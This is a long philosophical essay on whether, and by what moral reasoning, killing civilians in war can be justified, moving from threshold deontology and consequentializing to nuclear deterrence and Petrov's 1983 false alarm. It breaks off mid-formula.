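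Brandt held that the welfare of enemy civilians counts the same as anyone else's, and that enemy soldiers have as much right to life as American ones. A country therefore may not use whatever methods keep its own deaths lowest. Brandt thought the United States had shown too little restraint in 1945, at least in dropping the second atomic bomb without first negotiating patiently. But he thought a country fighting for a decent way of life could use small nuclear weapons if nothing else would stop a catastrophic invasion.

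Nagel objected that this last principle is useful only to the side that is in the right. The matching advice to the other side would be to surrender, but no government that has gone to war believes it should surrender. Each side will put enormous value on its own cause, whether liberty or the victory of socialism, so almost any weapon will seem justified. Nagel wanted rules that mortal enemies could both accept, and he thought protecting people who are not fighting could be one.

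This objection is strong against Brandt's principle but weaker against his method. Someone choosing rules by their results can expect both sides to think they are right, and can therefore leave out any exception that depends on the justice of the cause. Brandt suggested imagining nations that agree on rules before they know which of them will be stronger in the next war. Their rules might well include a flat ban on attacking cities.

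A second objection to the method itself concerns a commander who understands why the rule exists and is sure that breaking it this time would save lives. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics say that obeying the rule would be irrational "rule-worship", while breaking it would mean going back to judging each act by its results. The reason for the rule could instead be hidden from the people who have to follow it, but then nobody could defend the rule to them openly.

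Defenders of the method mostly reply by pointing to training and character. In *Rules of war and moral reasoning*, R. M. Hare (1972) proposes two levels of moral thinking: teachers should instil general principles that usually lead to the best results, while more specific principles can help with particular cases. *Jus in Bello and the Sophisticated Utilitarian* recommends intensive moral education so that officers stay committed to the rules of war. This is sensible, because a commander who feels certain that a case is the rare exception to the rule may be frightened or badly informed, and the rule exists partly to protect other people from commanders who act on such certainty. However, this reply does not help with a case in which the commander is right.

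Critics also say that this approach misdescribes why killing civilians is wrong. If the ban exists only because it has good results, it is hard to explain why a commander who breaks it wrongs the people killed. William Shaw nonetheless argues that utilitarianism provides the most plausible basis for the accepted rules of war. Walzer objects that utilitarianism "lacks creative power". In his view, it can endorse the rules armies already have, or advise breaking them, but it would not have produced them.

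### Supreme emergency

In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), Walzer keeps the ban on killing civilians even for a country that is losing an ordinary war. He lets it give way only in a "supreme emergency", a phrase he takes from Winston Churchill. The danger must be close and, like the enslavement or destruction of a whole political community, far worse than an ordinary defeat.

Walzer's example is Britain after the fall of France in 1940. Germany seemed close to winning, and Britain could strike back only with bombers, which were too inaccurate to hit most targets smaller than a city. Walzer thinks bombing German cities may have been defensible at that point, but that defence no longer held once the Soviet Union and the United States had joined the war and a German victory was no longer close. Most of the Germans killed in the raids died after this.

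Japan was close to defeat in August 1945, so Walzer does not think the exception covers the bombing of Hiroshima. He thinks the United States could have accepted less than unconditional surrender, and that it owed the Japanese people an attempt to negotiate before any such attack.

John Rawls, who had fought in the Pacific as an infantryman, came to a similar conclusion in *Fifty Years after Hiroshima* (1995). He allowed an exemption from the ban in extreme crises, and thought it applied to Britain while Britain fought Germany alone, and possibly until the German defeat at Stalingrad. He thought it did not apply to the bombing of Dresden in February 1945 or at any point in the American war against Japan. He considered the fire raids on Japanese cities and the atomic bombings great wrongs. In his view, without such a crisis, the prospect of more deaths in an invasion could not justify the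 bombing.

Kamm uses Walzer's idea to argue the opposite, pointing to the people who were dying under Japanese occupation. But Walzer's exception would require bombing Japanese cities to be the only way to save a community from destruction, regardless of the number of deaths, and by August 1945 Japan was under blockade and losing its empire. Kamm's evidence is a monthly death toll, so his argument is really that enough lives were at stake, which is a threshold view.

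Walzer's test has its own drawback. It might permit a small nation to bomb cities to prevent its own destruction, but forbid an alliance to do the same to save more people across many countries, none of which is about to be destroyed. Walzer thinks a political community is worth more than the sum of its members' lives because it also carries a way of life from one generation to the next. Someone who disagrees has little reason to draw the line where he does.

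Governments may also misuse the exception. At the symposium that Rains and McRee recorded, the philosopher Robert Gurland argued that nations at war nearly always believe their way of life is under threat, and that desperate governments abandon rules they agreed to earlier. He concluded that using nuclear weapons could never be permissible. He was criticising Brandt, but the point applies to Walzer too. Walzer's requirement that the danger be close gives some protection because outsiders can often check it, as they could in June 1940, when newspapers reported where the German army was.

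### A ban with a number attached

On a threshold view, the ban can give way even if no nation's survival is at stake. Nobody may kill an innocent person to save two or three others, on this view, but the killing becomes permissible or even required when it would save enough people. The legal philosopher Larry Alexander describes and attacks the view in *Deontology at the Threshold* (2000).

Two Israeli legal scholars, Zamir and Medina (2010), in *Law, Economics, and Morality*, propose adding constraints of this kind to cost-benefit analysis. They want them to apply to governments too. In *Private and public morality*, a chapter of the same book, they reject the idea that constraints are for private individuals and that lawmakers should look only at results. A simple formula for such a constraint allows a deliberate killing only if

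$$S - k > a + b\,k$$

Here *S* is the number of people who would otherwise die, *k* is the number the attacker kills, *a* is a fixed minimum, and *b* is the net number of lives the attacker must save for each person killed. If *a* and *b* are both zero, any net saving of lives is enough, as in ordinary outcome-based reasoning. Under an absolute ban, no value of *S* is high enough.

In the invented attack on the rocket crew's families, the commander kills 6 people to save 20, a net saving of 14 if success is certain. With *a* = 0 and *b* = 10, the commander would need a net saving of more than 60, so the attack is wrong. If the rockets threatened 100 people, the net saving would be 94 and the attack would be permissible.

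| Fixed minimum (*a*) | Lives per person killed (*b*) | People in danger needed to justify killing 6 | People in danger needed to justify killing 214,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 7 | just over 214,000 |
| 0 | 10 | 67 | about 2.4 million |
| 100 | 10 | 167 | about 2.4 million |
| 0 | 100 | 607 | about 21.6 million |
| 0 | 1,000 | 6,007 | about 214 million |

The last column uses the higher estimate of deaths in Hiroshima and Nagasaki. On every forecast, an invasion would have killed more people than the bombing did, which favors the bombing if each life counts once. With *b* = 10, the result depends on the forecast. The planners' figures imply 590,000 to 1.2 million deaths in an invasion, excluding deaths in the rest of Asia, and that is too few to justify the bombing. Stimson's million American casualties imply about 3 million deaths, which is enough if an invasion was the only alternative.

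A single ratio also gives strange results at different scales. Someone might reasonably refuse to kill 6 people unless thousands of others were in danger. The same ratio of 1,000 would permit the atomic bombings only if 214 million people were in danger, about three times the population of Japan at the time. The ratio could fall as the number killed rises, but someone would have to say how fast.

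### Why ten?

Critics of threshold views say that any figure is arbitrary. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it, why should the threshold be 1,000 lives and not 900 or 2,000? Cook's Arizona State University thesis, which defends thresholds, discusses a version of this objection from the philosopher Anthony Ellis, in which terrorists will blow up a hijacked plane with 400 people on board unless someone murders an innocent person. If murder would be wrong to save one passenger but right to save all 400, it must become right at some number in between. Ellis thinks nothing could determine that number, because the wrongness of murder does not depend on any goal, whereas the case for saving the passengers depends entirely on one, and he sees no common scale for comparing them.

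Alexander's other objection concerns cases near the threshold. With *a* = 0 and *b* = 10, killing the crew's families is wrong if 66 people are in danger and permissible if 67 are. Someone who wants to save the 66 could therefore bring one more person into the town, which would make the killing permissible, and all 67 would survive. A defender of thresholds can refuse to count anyone who was put in danger for this purpose. But if a bus driver happens to stop in the town for coffee, the driver's arrival still makes it permissible to kill six people.

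The usual reply is that morality and law are full of vague boundaries. No one can say exactly when force becomes unreasonable, but courts still have to decide whether a defendant used too much. Where the law needs a precise line, it picks a somewhat arbitrary one, such as 18 for voting. In the same way, someone can be sure that saving two lives would not justify killing civilians but saving two million would, without knowing where the threshold lies. This answers the claim that thresholds can't exist. It is less help to a commander whose case falls in the uncertain area, because setting the threshold slightly wrong could get a family killed, a far greater harm than setting the voting age slightly wrong.

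Cook suggests replacing the line with a range. In the hijacking, murder might be wrong if it would save fewer than 50 people, optional between 50 and 100, and required above 100. He says this matches common sense, because people's intuitions become unclear in the middle. But uncertainty usually suggests that a case is hard, which does not show that both choices are permissible. One extra passenger can also still change the verdict at either end of the range.

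A recent argument about a different threshold, how much of some quality a being needs before it matters morally, may do better. *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* rejects the reply that such thresholds are merely vague, and argues that crossing one brings only a moderate change. If the same is true of killing, the reasons for and against it are already almost equal at 66 lives, so it is not surprising that one more life makes the killing permissible.

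That makes the bus driver less of a problem, but it also brings the threshold view closer to outcome-based reasoning. With *a* = 0 and *b* = 10, the formula is just a total in which each person the attacker deliberately kills counts 11 times. Cook insists that a difference remains, because a killing above the threshold is still somewhat wrong and may leave a moral remainder, but the formula represents neither.

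The formula also does not specify what counts as one act. If Hiroshima and Nagasaki were a single decision, a large enough saving of lives could justify both bombs, even if the first alone would have ended the war. The second bomb needs its own justification if the two were separate decisions. With about 74,000 dead in Nagasaki and a ratio of 10, there would have to have been more than 814,000 people still in danger after Hiroshima whom only the bombing of another city could save.

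## Can a moral prohibition be written as a number?

A rule that demands ten extra lives saved for each person deliberately killed is equivalent to counting each victim 11 times, and other constraints might be expressed as numbers in the same way. Philosophers call the general project "consequentializing". They take a moral theory that contains constraints and look for a ranking of outcomes by which the acts the theory permits always have the best outcomes. Douglas Portmore argues in *Consequentializing moral theories* (2007) that such a ranking exists for any plausible theory. If he is right, a commander could obey a ban on killing civilians by maximising a score.

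### Putting the act into its outcome

*Consequentialize This* (Brown, 2011) quotes a method from the philosopher James Dreier, which is to take the features of an act that a theory treats as relevant and "build them into the consequences". If the theory forbids breaking promises, a broken promise counts as a bad result. If the ban is absolute, it gets a negative weight that no amount of good can offset.

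The recipe requires an outcome to include the act itself as well as its effects. The table for the invented rocket strike listed only effects. If the act is included too, six deliberate killings and six deaths as a side effect are different outcomes, and an analyst can give them different values.

Giving deliberate killing extra weight does not protect the families, however, because the rocket crew are also about to kill deliberately, and they will kill 20 people in the town. If every deliberate killing counts as 11 deaths, bombing the families counts as 66 deaths and letting the rockets fire counts as 220. Robert Nozick called this kind of view a "utilitarianism of rights". It minimizes the total number of violations, so it permits one murder to prevent two.

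The usual solution is to let the values depend on who is choosing. Emet argues in *Agent-Relative Restrictions and Agent-Relative Value* that a ranking of outcomes can capture a restriction on killing only if the values vary in this way. In the commander's ranking, a killing by the commander then counts 11 times as much as a killing by the enemy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* gives an example in which Abe can prevent Bert and Carl from breaking their promises by breaking his own. A bystander has no good reason to prefer that Abe keep his promise, but Abe does, because he has a special responsibility for his own promises.

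The values also have to depend on when the agent is choosing. Tarsney, in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, points out that a constraint against lying forbids a lie now even if it is the only way for the liar to avoid telling five equally wrong lies later. Suppose the commander knows that, unless the families die tonight, he will give in to pressure next week and murder 12 other people. The constraint still forbids bombing the families, so only the killings he commits in tonight's choice can carry the extra weight. For an agent *i* choosing at time *t*, the value of an outcome *o* is

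$$V_{i,t}(o) = -D(o) - b\,K_{i,t}(o)$$

where *D* is the number of people who die, *K* is the number whom this agent deliberately kills in this choice, and *b* is the extra weight. The table uses *b* = 10 and assumes that the bombing would work.

| Deaths that count 11 times | Bomb 6 relatives, or let the enemy murder 20 people | Bomb 6 relatives tonight, or murder 12 other people next week |
|---|---|---|
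| None | −6 or −20: bomb | −6 or −12: bomb |
| All deliberate killings | −66 or −220: bomb | −66 or −132: bomb |
| All the commander's own deliberate killings | −66 or −20: **hold fire** | −66 or −132: bomb |
| Only those in tonight's choice | −66 or −20: **hold fire** | −66 or −12: **hold fire** |

Only the bottom row matches the constraint in both cases. Its scores no longer measure how good or bad the world is overall, because the same 20 deaths in the town count as 20 for this commander and as 220 for the enemy officer who orders the rockets to fire.

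### What a single ranking cannot represent

Brown asked which moral theories fit one ranking that everyone shares. He defined consequentialism as the view that there is exactly one ranking of possible worlds, and that an act is right if and only if no alternative would bring about a better world. He proved that a theory fits this definition if and only if it satisfies three conditions.

The condition he calls agent neutrality requires that two people choosing among the same outcomes have the same permissible options. Constraints, such as a prohibition on violating rights, conflict with this condition. Suppose that in one world you violate someone's rights and I violate nobody's, and in a second world our roles are reversed. If each of us must avoid violating rights, you ought to choose the second world and I ought to choose the first.

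Brown's next condition requires every choice to include at least one permissible option. An absolute ban can fail this condition if a person can end up in a situation where every option violates somebody's rights. Nagel thought this might happen even to a blameless person. One proposed repair is to rank the options in a circle, so that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Every option then loses to another, which makes them all wrong. But numbers cannot form such a circle, because if A's number is higher than B's and B's is higher than C's, A's must be higher than C's. Dreier prefers to reject as implausible the theories that allow such situations.

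The remaining condition, dominance, requires that if one option is right and another is wrong when both are available, the wrong one stays wrong whenever the right one is available. Brown's counterexample is a lenient theory on which an option is right if it produces at least 80% as much well-being as the best one. When the options are worth 100, 80 and 120, choosing the 80 is wrong. It becomes right if a 60 replaces the 120, even though the 100 is available both times, and no fixed ranking of worlds can reproduce that pattern.

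Brown argues that giving each person a separate ranking does not solve the problem. Nobody has to choose between an outcome for themselves as agent and an outcome for someone else as agent, so many different ways of comparing the two fit the theory equally well. He concludes that such theories give each person a different thing to maximise. Howard disagrees in *Consequentialism and the Agent's Point of View*, arguing that constraints are consistent with a shared standard of value if people assess outcomes in the first person.

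An army might not care which of them is right, since it could give each commander a separate score. But it could not then add the scores together, because headquarters would again be minimising the total number of murders its commanders commit, and could order one commander to bomb a family to stop two others from doing the same.

### Reproducing a verdict and explaining it

For most moral theories, placing the outcome of every permitted act above the outcomes of the forbidden alternatives guarantees a ranking that matches the theory. Whoever draws up the ranking must already know which acts are permissible.

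The weight of 10 in the table has the same limitation. I could have picked any *b* above about 2.3 and still protected the families from a commander trying to save 20 people. Judgments about more cases would narrow the range, and a formula fitted to them would predict what the constraint requires in new cases. Those predictions can be wrong if a new case differs in a way the formula leaves out.

Philosophers who consequentialize moral theories disagree about what this achieves. Dreier thinks a theory and its matching ranking are one view in two notations, like 100 degrees Celsius and 212 degrees Fahrenheit. Others think the rewritten theory is an improvement because they find compelling the idea that people should bring about the outcome they have most reason to prefer. But utilitarianism can also be rewritten in Kantian terms. A Kantian who judges acts by whether they show proper respect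 for humanity could add that an act shows respect if and only if it maximises pleasure. The resulting theory would agree with every utilitarian verdict, but that would not show that utilitarians are Kantians.

Philosophers also dispute whether a ranking of outcomes can explain why an act is wrong. The British philosopher W. D. Ross argued that if a broken promise is bad, it is bad because breaking promises is wrong. More recently, Christopher Howard considered a case in which the mafia will kill five strangers unless you kill a sixth. He argues that a consequentialist has to explain the ban on killing the sixth by saying that you should prefer to keep your own hands clean, when the real reason is the value of the person you would kill. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defenders of the project reply that respect for the victim can come first, giving you a duty to prefer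 not to kill him, and that this preference then determines the ranking.

That reply is consistent, but it means the ranking only records a verdict that the reason has already settled. A commander who held fire and told the town's survivors, "my own killings count 11 times," would be restating his decision without giving a reason for it.

### A small chance of murder

A number could still be useful when the facts are uncertain. The philosopher Seth Lazar says his interest in consequentializing is purely instrumental, because it lets him apply decision theory to constraints when people have imperfect information. In *Duty and Doubt*, he argues that the central ideas of simple decision theory should not put off defenders of constraints, even though the theory looks like consequentialist reasoning.

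Suppose a commander wants to kill a man whom analysts have identified as the leader of a rocket unit, but there is an 8% chance that they are wrong and he is innocent. If murdering an innocent person has a value of minus infinity, the strike's expected value is also minus infinity, because 8% of an infinite amount is still infinite. A strike with a one-in-a-million chance of a mistake has the same expected value, so the calculation rules out every strike that carries this risk and can't rank a safer one above a riskier one. If holding fire also carries a tiny chance of breaking some absolute duty, its expected value is minus infinity too, and the calculation gives the commander no way to choose. Tarsney calls the general problem "Pascalian paralysis".

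A prohibition on murder can take strict priority without infinite numbers. The commander could compare options by their chance of murder and use other considerations only to break ties. This rule would favour the more careful strike, but it would favour holding fire whenever that carried a lower chance of murder, however many lives the strike would save.

In *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, Huemer (2010) describes two other answers an absolutist could give. The first is to apply the ban only when the agent is certain of breaking it. But almost nothing is certain, so a commander could shoot a man who was 99% likely to be innocent if enough depended on it. The second is to choose a limit and forbid any act whose chance of being murder is above it.

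Huemer argues that the doctrine of double effect does not avoid the choice, even though people may know what they intend when they do not know what will happen. He gives the example of a pilot who bombs a city to terrify its government. The pilot admits killing the inhabitants on purpose but says that their innocence was no part of the plan, which would have worked just as well if they had all been soldiers. To condemn this pilot, the doctrine has to forbid intentionally killing people whom the killer has good reason to think innocent. Its defenders then have to say how likely it must be that the victims are innocent.

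### Two strikes at 8%

Smith and Jackson (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, showed why a limit is hard to defend. In their example, two skiers are about to set off separate avalanches that will each kill ten people. You can save each group only by shooting the skier who threatens it. You may kill a deliberate attacker but not someone who endangers others innocently, and you do not know which either skier is.

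Now give the commander two suspected rocket leaders in different towns, each with an independent 8% chance of being innocent, and a limit of 10%. Each strike is permissible alone. The chance that at least one of *n* such strikes kills an innocent man is

$$1 - (1 - 0.08)^n$$

which is about 15% for two strikes and 57% for ten. The limit therefore allows each strike but forbids the pair, even though neither strike affects the other. Huemer thinks this violates a very plausible principle: if it is right to do one thing whether or not you do another, and right to do the other whether or not you do the one, it is right to do both.

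An absolutist could apply the limit to the whole series, so that after one strike the other becomes wrong. Over a campaign of 100 equally risky strikes, a total limit of 10% would limit each strike to a risk of about 0.1%. Someone would also have to decide whose strikes to count. If the total includes everyone's, a stranger's attack yesterday could make today's attack wrong. If each commander has a separate total, a newcomer could be permitted a strike that would be wrong for an experienced colleague. Huemer makes a similar point about juries, where a juror who had already convicted someone with a 4% chance of innocence would need stronger evidence at the next trial.

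Another reply is to apply the limit to each potential victim separately. Neither man faces a risk above 8%, so the commander may strike both. This fits the idea that constraints protect individuals, who can each object to their own risk. But Huemer imagines a soldier who can end a war in either of two ways. He can shoot one man who has a 10.1% chance of being innocent, or he can let a computer choose one of ten cities at random and destroy it with a nuclear missile. Each city has a million innocent inhabitants, and each inhabitant has exactly a 10% chance of being killed. A 10% limit on individual risk forbids the shooting and allows the missile, which is certain to kill a million people. I think this is a decisive objection to using individual risk as the only test.

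Tarsney defends judging each choice separately and offers a less arbitrary way to set the limit. One option "stochastically dominates" another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value, and more likely to reach some level. A ticket that pays $2 if a coin lands tails dominates one that pays $1 if it lands heads, because it gives the same chance of winning at least $1 and a better chance of winning $2. Suppose keeping an absolute duty is better than any ordinary good and breaking it is worse than any ordinary harm. Then, in the simplest cases, holding fire dominates once the chance that the target is innocent reaches 50%.

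The 50% threshold is derived rather than invented, but it is far too high for killing. Tarsney accepts that a judge should not ignore a 49% chance of punishing an innocent person. He treats the result as a minimum requirement that other principles could make stricter, but those principles would have to justify a lower threshold.

Tarsney's view also has the strange result that the commander may kill both men with one missile only if it is also possible to kill either man alone. If that option exists, Tarsney counts the decision as two choices and permits both killings. If the commander must kill both or neither, there is only one choice, and its 15% risk exceeds a 10% limit.

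Tarsney admits that this is very counterintuitive, but he argues that every absolutist has to accept something about as bad. He starts with a person who takes a 1% risk of killing an innocent person to save ten others. If that is permissible, a thousand people may each do it, and one person may do it a thousand times. That person could take all the risks at once by pressing one button. The risks could then be linked so that exactly ten innocent people are certain to die, and finally the person could learn their names. Each change seems too small to matter morally, but by the end someone is knowingly killing ten named people to save 10,000.

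### Giving the ban a finite weight

To solve this, Huemer gives up the infinite weight. If killing an innocent person for certain has a finite weight *W*, a probability *p* of doing so has a weight of *pW*. With *W* at 11 deaths, a strike with an 8% risk of killing an innocent person counts as 0.88 of a death. Two such strikes count as 1.76 deaths and save twice as many people, so if each is worth carrying out, both are. With *W* at 1,000, each strike would have to save more than 80 people.

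The seriousness of a possible wrong matters as well as its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* repeats Frank Jackson's example of a doctor treating a minor skin complaint. One drug will probably relieve it without curing it. Of two others, one would cure the patient completely and the other would kill him, but the doctor cannot tell which is which. The doctor should obviously prescribe the mild drug, even though it is certain not to be the best treatment and either of the others might be. Lazar (2019), in *Deontological Decision Theory and the Grounds of Subjective Permissibility*, asks whether people who are uncertain should aim to act permissibly or to satisfy the moral reasons behind the permissions. Jackson's example supports aiming to satisfy the reasons, because they can differ in strength.

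If the prohibition on murder has a finite weight, a large enough benefit can justify even an act that is certain to be murder. Huemer sees little evidence for an absolute ban and is content to give it up. Tarsney thinks that using finite weights loses most of what was distinctive about moral constraints. Someone who already accepted a threshold above which benefits override the ban loses much less, but must now treat a 1% risk of killing each of a hundred people as equivalent to the certain killing of one.

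Lazar and Lee-Stronach (2019), in *Axiological absolutism and risk*, argue that absolutists can answer the problem of risk with orthodox expected utility theory. A finite scale can preserve some strict priority if the value of the lesser good has a ceiling. Suppose a murder scores −100, while military advantage can approach +50 but never reach it. No advantage could then justify a certain murder, but a large one could justify an 8% risk of murder, which has an expected score of only −8. However, each further gain is worth less than the one before, so a strike may be wrong only because the army has already won so much. A ceiling on the value of saving lives would be even harder to accept, since the millionth person rescued would count for almost nothing.

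Finite weights also turn permissions into duties. If 67 people are in danger and each deliberate killing counts as 11 deaths, bombing the rocket crew's families scores −66 and holding fire scores −67. A commander who must choose the highest score has to bomb them. In *Deontological decision theory and lesser-evil options*, Lazar and Graham defend the view that an otherwise wrongful act that is justified as the lesser evil is often permissible but not required. On that view, a commander who still refused to kill the families might have done nothing wrong. Changing the weights would not be enough to represent this, because the rule requiring the highest score would also have to change.

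## Does outcome-based reasoning hold up for nuclear threats and nuclear retaliation?

A government that practises nuclear deterrence risks deliberately killing millions of innocent people, whereas a commander who shoots a suspected rocket leader takes a small risk of killing one innocent man. The government threatens to destroy an enemy's cities if the enemy attacks, in the hope of preventing both the attack and the retaliation. If the threat fails, the government has to decide whether to kill those millions after the attack has already happened.

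### Intending what it would be wrong to do

The American philosopher Gregory Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, imagined a superpower whose only reliable protection against nuclear attack is a threat to retaliate. Bluffing would probably fail because leaks or spies would reveal it to the rival, so the country must actually intend to retaliate. But retaliation would kill many millions of civilians, and the fallout might destroy the human race. Kavka supposes that the country would therefore have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate if it were attacked.

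Suppose a country has a 10% chance of suffering a nuclear attack that kills 100 million people if it makes no threat to retaliate (the numbers here are invented). A sincere threat lowers that chance to 1%, but if the attack still comes, the retaliation kills another 100 million. The threat cuts the expected number of deaths from 10 million to 2 million, so a leader who goes by results should make it. Once the attack has happened, though, retaliating adds 100 million deaths and prevents none, so the leader would be wrong to retaliate even though it was right to form the intention.

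This paradox doesn't depend on a purely outcome-based morality. Kavka assumes only that results should determine the choice when enormous harm and injustice are at stake and the best option carries at most a small risk of doing something absolutely forbidden. Someone who accepts an absolute ban on killing the innocent can accept this assumption, as long as the ban doesn't cover every risk of killing them.

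The paradox conflicts with the very plausible principle that it is wrong to intend what one knows to be wrong. A man who plans to kill his neighbour at the next insult is hardly better if the insult never comes. Kavka replies that the principle seems obvious because an intention usually affects the world only by leading to the act. A deterrent intention also affects what the enemy does, and if it prevents the attack, the retaliation never happens.

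Kavka also argues that a good and rational leader could not form this intention, because people can't rationally intend to do something they see conclusive reasons not to do. A vengeful leader would have no such difficulty. It could therefore be right for good leaders to corrupt themselves, perhaps through re-education that left them willing to take revenge, and wrong for vengeful leaders to reform. Nagel had written in *War and Massacre* that the idea of justifiably sacrificing one's moral integrity is incoherent, because doing what is justified preserves it. Kavka answers that a person can be justified in starting a process that will make them worse later.

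This result is awkward for outcome-based reasoning because it implies that leaders should become people who will ignore calculations of outcomes when the most lives are at stake.

### Can the threat justify the act?

Some philosophers try to resolve the paradox by judging the threat and the act alike. The British philosopher Anthony Kenny concluded that the intention to retaliate was wrong because retaliating would be wrong. In *The Logic of Deterrence*, he argues that retaliating would not even serve the interests of a country that had suffered a nuclear attack.

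The philosopher David Gauthier originally reasoned in the other direction, arguing that if it was rational to make a sincere threat, it was also rational to carry it out. Dworkin (1985), in *Nuclear Intentions*, similarly held that someone who makes a legitimate threat needs no separate justification for carrying it out.

Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, withdrew his defence for the most destructive threats. He was writing about what serves a person's own aims, and left morality aside. In his example, two farmers share the upkeep of a lane, and one threatens to let it go to ruin if the other stops helping. If the other stops anyway, carrying out the threat leaves the first farmer with no usable lane, which is worse than maintaining it alone. By then, the first farmer also knows that making the threat was a mistake.

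A general policy of making threats can leave an agent better off overall, even if carrying out one of the threats brings a loss. If a firm's policy of always retaliating against price cuts has gained it 200 and retaliating once costs 50, the firm is still 150 ahead. But if retaliating costs 10,000, the earlier gains can't cover the loss. Gauthier calls a threat "apocalyptic" if carrying it out would bring disaster on the person who made it, and concludes that a rational agent cannot knowingly and sincerely make such a threat. He admits that a rational agent may therefore be unable to make a threat that would have prevented a serious misfortune.

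The American philosopher David Lewis (1984), in *Devil's bargains and the real world*, sees no need to give the threat and the act the same verdict. Forming an intention today and retaliating tomorrow are two acts, so one can be right and the other wrong. He also sees no need for a single verdict on each person involved. If the paradox were real, the crews of missile silos and submarines would be protecting their country in the best way possible while standing ready to commit a massacre.

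Lewis is right about the logic, and someone who judges only by results can accept his answer. But that answer depends on the assumption that the threat is worth its risk.

### A small chance of a vast disaster

The invented figures of 10% and 1% made the threat very effective. The American philosopher Douglas Lackey compared deterrence with the alternative of the United States giving up its nuclear weapons on its own, and reached the opposite conclusion. Lackey (1985), in *Immoral Risks*, restates the argument. A two-sided nuclear war under deterrence would cause at least fifteen times as many casualties as a one-sided attack on a disarmed United States. If human lives are the main measure, deterrence is better only when

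$$15\,p < q$$

where *p* is the chance of a two-sided war under deterrence and *q* is the chance of a one-sided attack after disarmament. Lackey did not believe that deterrence made war fifteen times less likely.

Nobody has a reliable figure for either chance. The main evidence about *p* is that no nuclear war has happened in the 77 years since the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949. This evidence is weak, as the table shows for several assumed levels of risk.

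| Assumed annual chance of a two-sided war | Chance of 77 years without one | Annual chance of a one-sided attack above which deterrence is better |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93% | 1.5% |
| 0.5% | 68% | 7.5% |
| 1% | 46% | 15% |
| 3% | 10% | 45% |

The peaceful record is only about twice as likely at an annual risk of 0.1% as at 1%. No record exists for *q*, because no superpower has disarmed while its rival kept its weapons. Someone who guesses that *q* is 5% a year should keep the weapons if *p* is 0.1% and give them up if *p* is 0.5%, but the evidence is too weak to distinguish those two values of *p*.

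Defenders of deterrence also feared Soviet domination, and Cold War writers debated whether it was better to be "red" or dead. McMahan (1986) points out that every policy carried some risk of both. Suppose deterrence carries a 1% chance of a two-sided war that would kill 300 million people, and disarmament carries a 5% chance of a one-sided attack that would kill 20 million. Deterrence then leads to 2 million more expected deaths than disarmament. If disarmament also brings an additional 10% chance of domination, deterrence is still better only if domination is worse than 20 million deaths. Expertise on missiles cannot determine how to weigh political freedom against lives.

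A leader who trusts none of these figures could use one of two other rules. The first is to avoid the worst case, which favours disarmament because a two-sided war is the worst result on the list. The second is to minimise the chance of any disaster, which favours deterrence if disaster is less likely with it. The second rule requires knowing only which chance is smaller, and that may be all anyone knows. However, a leader who followed it would accept a 4.9% chance of 300 million deaths to avoid a 5% chance of 20 million.

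All these sums also leave out who has agreed to take the risk. By Lackey's count, the five countries practising deterrence in the mid-1980s held about a third of the world's population. Many people elsewhere could have died in a nuclear winter, the cooling that smoke from burning cities might cause. Lackey compares this risk with driving. If a nuclear winter would kill 200 million people outside the United States, and American drivers kill 20,000 people a year, deterrence would have to last 10,000 years without a catastrophe to be no deadlier than driving.

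### How much destruction is enough?

The size of a nuclear war depends partly on how much retaliation each side prepares. In the 1960s the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, set a requirement called "assured destruction", under which the United States had to be able to destroy a fixed share of the Soviet Union even after a surprise attack. By 1968 that share was a fifth to a quarter of its population and half of its industry.

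McNamara's staff calculated what different numbers of one-megaton warheads would do. If 100 reached their targets, they would kill 37 million people and destroy 59% of Soviet industry. With 400, they would kill 74 million people and destroy 76%. Doubling the number to 800 would kill another 22 million people but destroy only one more percentage point of industry. McNamara could use these figures to argue against buying ever more missiles, and in that respect the calculation probably did some good.

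The staff could calculate how much damage each extra warhead would add, but they had no comparable data on what frightened the Soviet government, so they could not show that losing a quarter of the population would deter Soviet leaders when losing a tenth would not. Lewis thought far less destruction would be enough, since the United States had deterred Stalin with an arsenal that was tiny by later standards.

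The criterion also reversed the usual role of civilian deaths in a moral calculation by setting a minimum number that the force had to be able to kill, and no maximum. McNamara wanted that capacity so that nobody would use it, but to meet the criterion, planners still had to work out how to kill some 50 million people.

### Five missiles

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early warning system reported that American missiles were approaching. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a computer error and did not tell his superiors that an attack had begun. The political scientists Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) write in *Delegating Destruction* that Soviet leaders might have ordered immediate retaliation if he had reported an attack. The system showed five missiles, and Petrov later explained that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five. Such a small attack would have left nearly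 all Soviet weapons ready to fire back.

Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a hypothesis after new evidence comes in, shows why this was good reasoning. If *A* is an attack and *n* is the number of missiles reported,

$$P(A \mid n) = \frac{P(A)\,P(n \mid A)}{P(A)\,P(n \mid A) + P(\text{no } A)\,P(n \mid \text{no } A)}$$

Every input in the table below is invented, including the 1 in 100,000 chance of an attack starting on any given night.

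| | Five missiles reported | Hundreds reported |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of this report if there is an attack | 1% | 95% |
| Chance of this report on a night with no attack | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| **Chance that the attack is real** | **about 1 in 10,000** | **about 90%** |

The result for five missiles barely depends on the invented numbers. If an attack was a hundred times more likely than the table assumes, because September 1983 was a tense month, the chance that the five missiles were real would still be only about 1%. If the original 1 in 100,000 was right but half of all attacks began with about five missiles, the chance would be about 0.5%. It reaches a third only with both changes together.

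The result for hundreds of missiles is much less reliable, because it depends on such false alarms being extremely rare. In November 1979, American warning computers showed a massive Soviet attack after data from a training exercise got into the live system. If a false alarm of that size happens once every ten years, the chance that a report of hundreds is real falls from 90% to about 3%. An officer could follow Petrov's reasoning perfectly and still be badly wrong about the larger attack, because nobody had enough experience with the system to know its error rate.

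### When the attack is certain

Even an officer who was sure of the attack would not know whether to retaliate. If *p* is the probability that the attack is real, retaliation saves lives on balance only if

$$p\,B > R + (1-p)\,H$$

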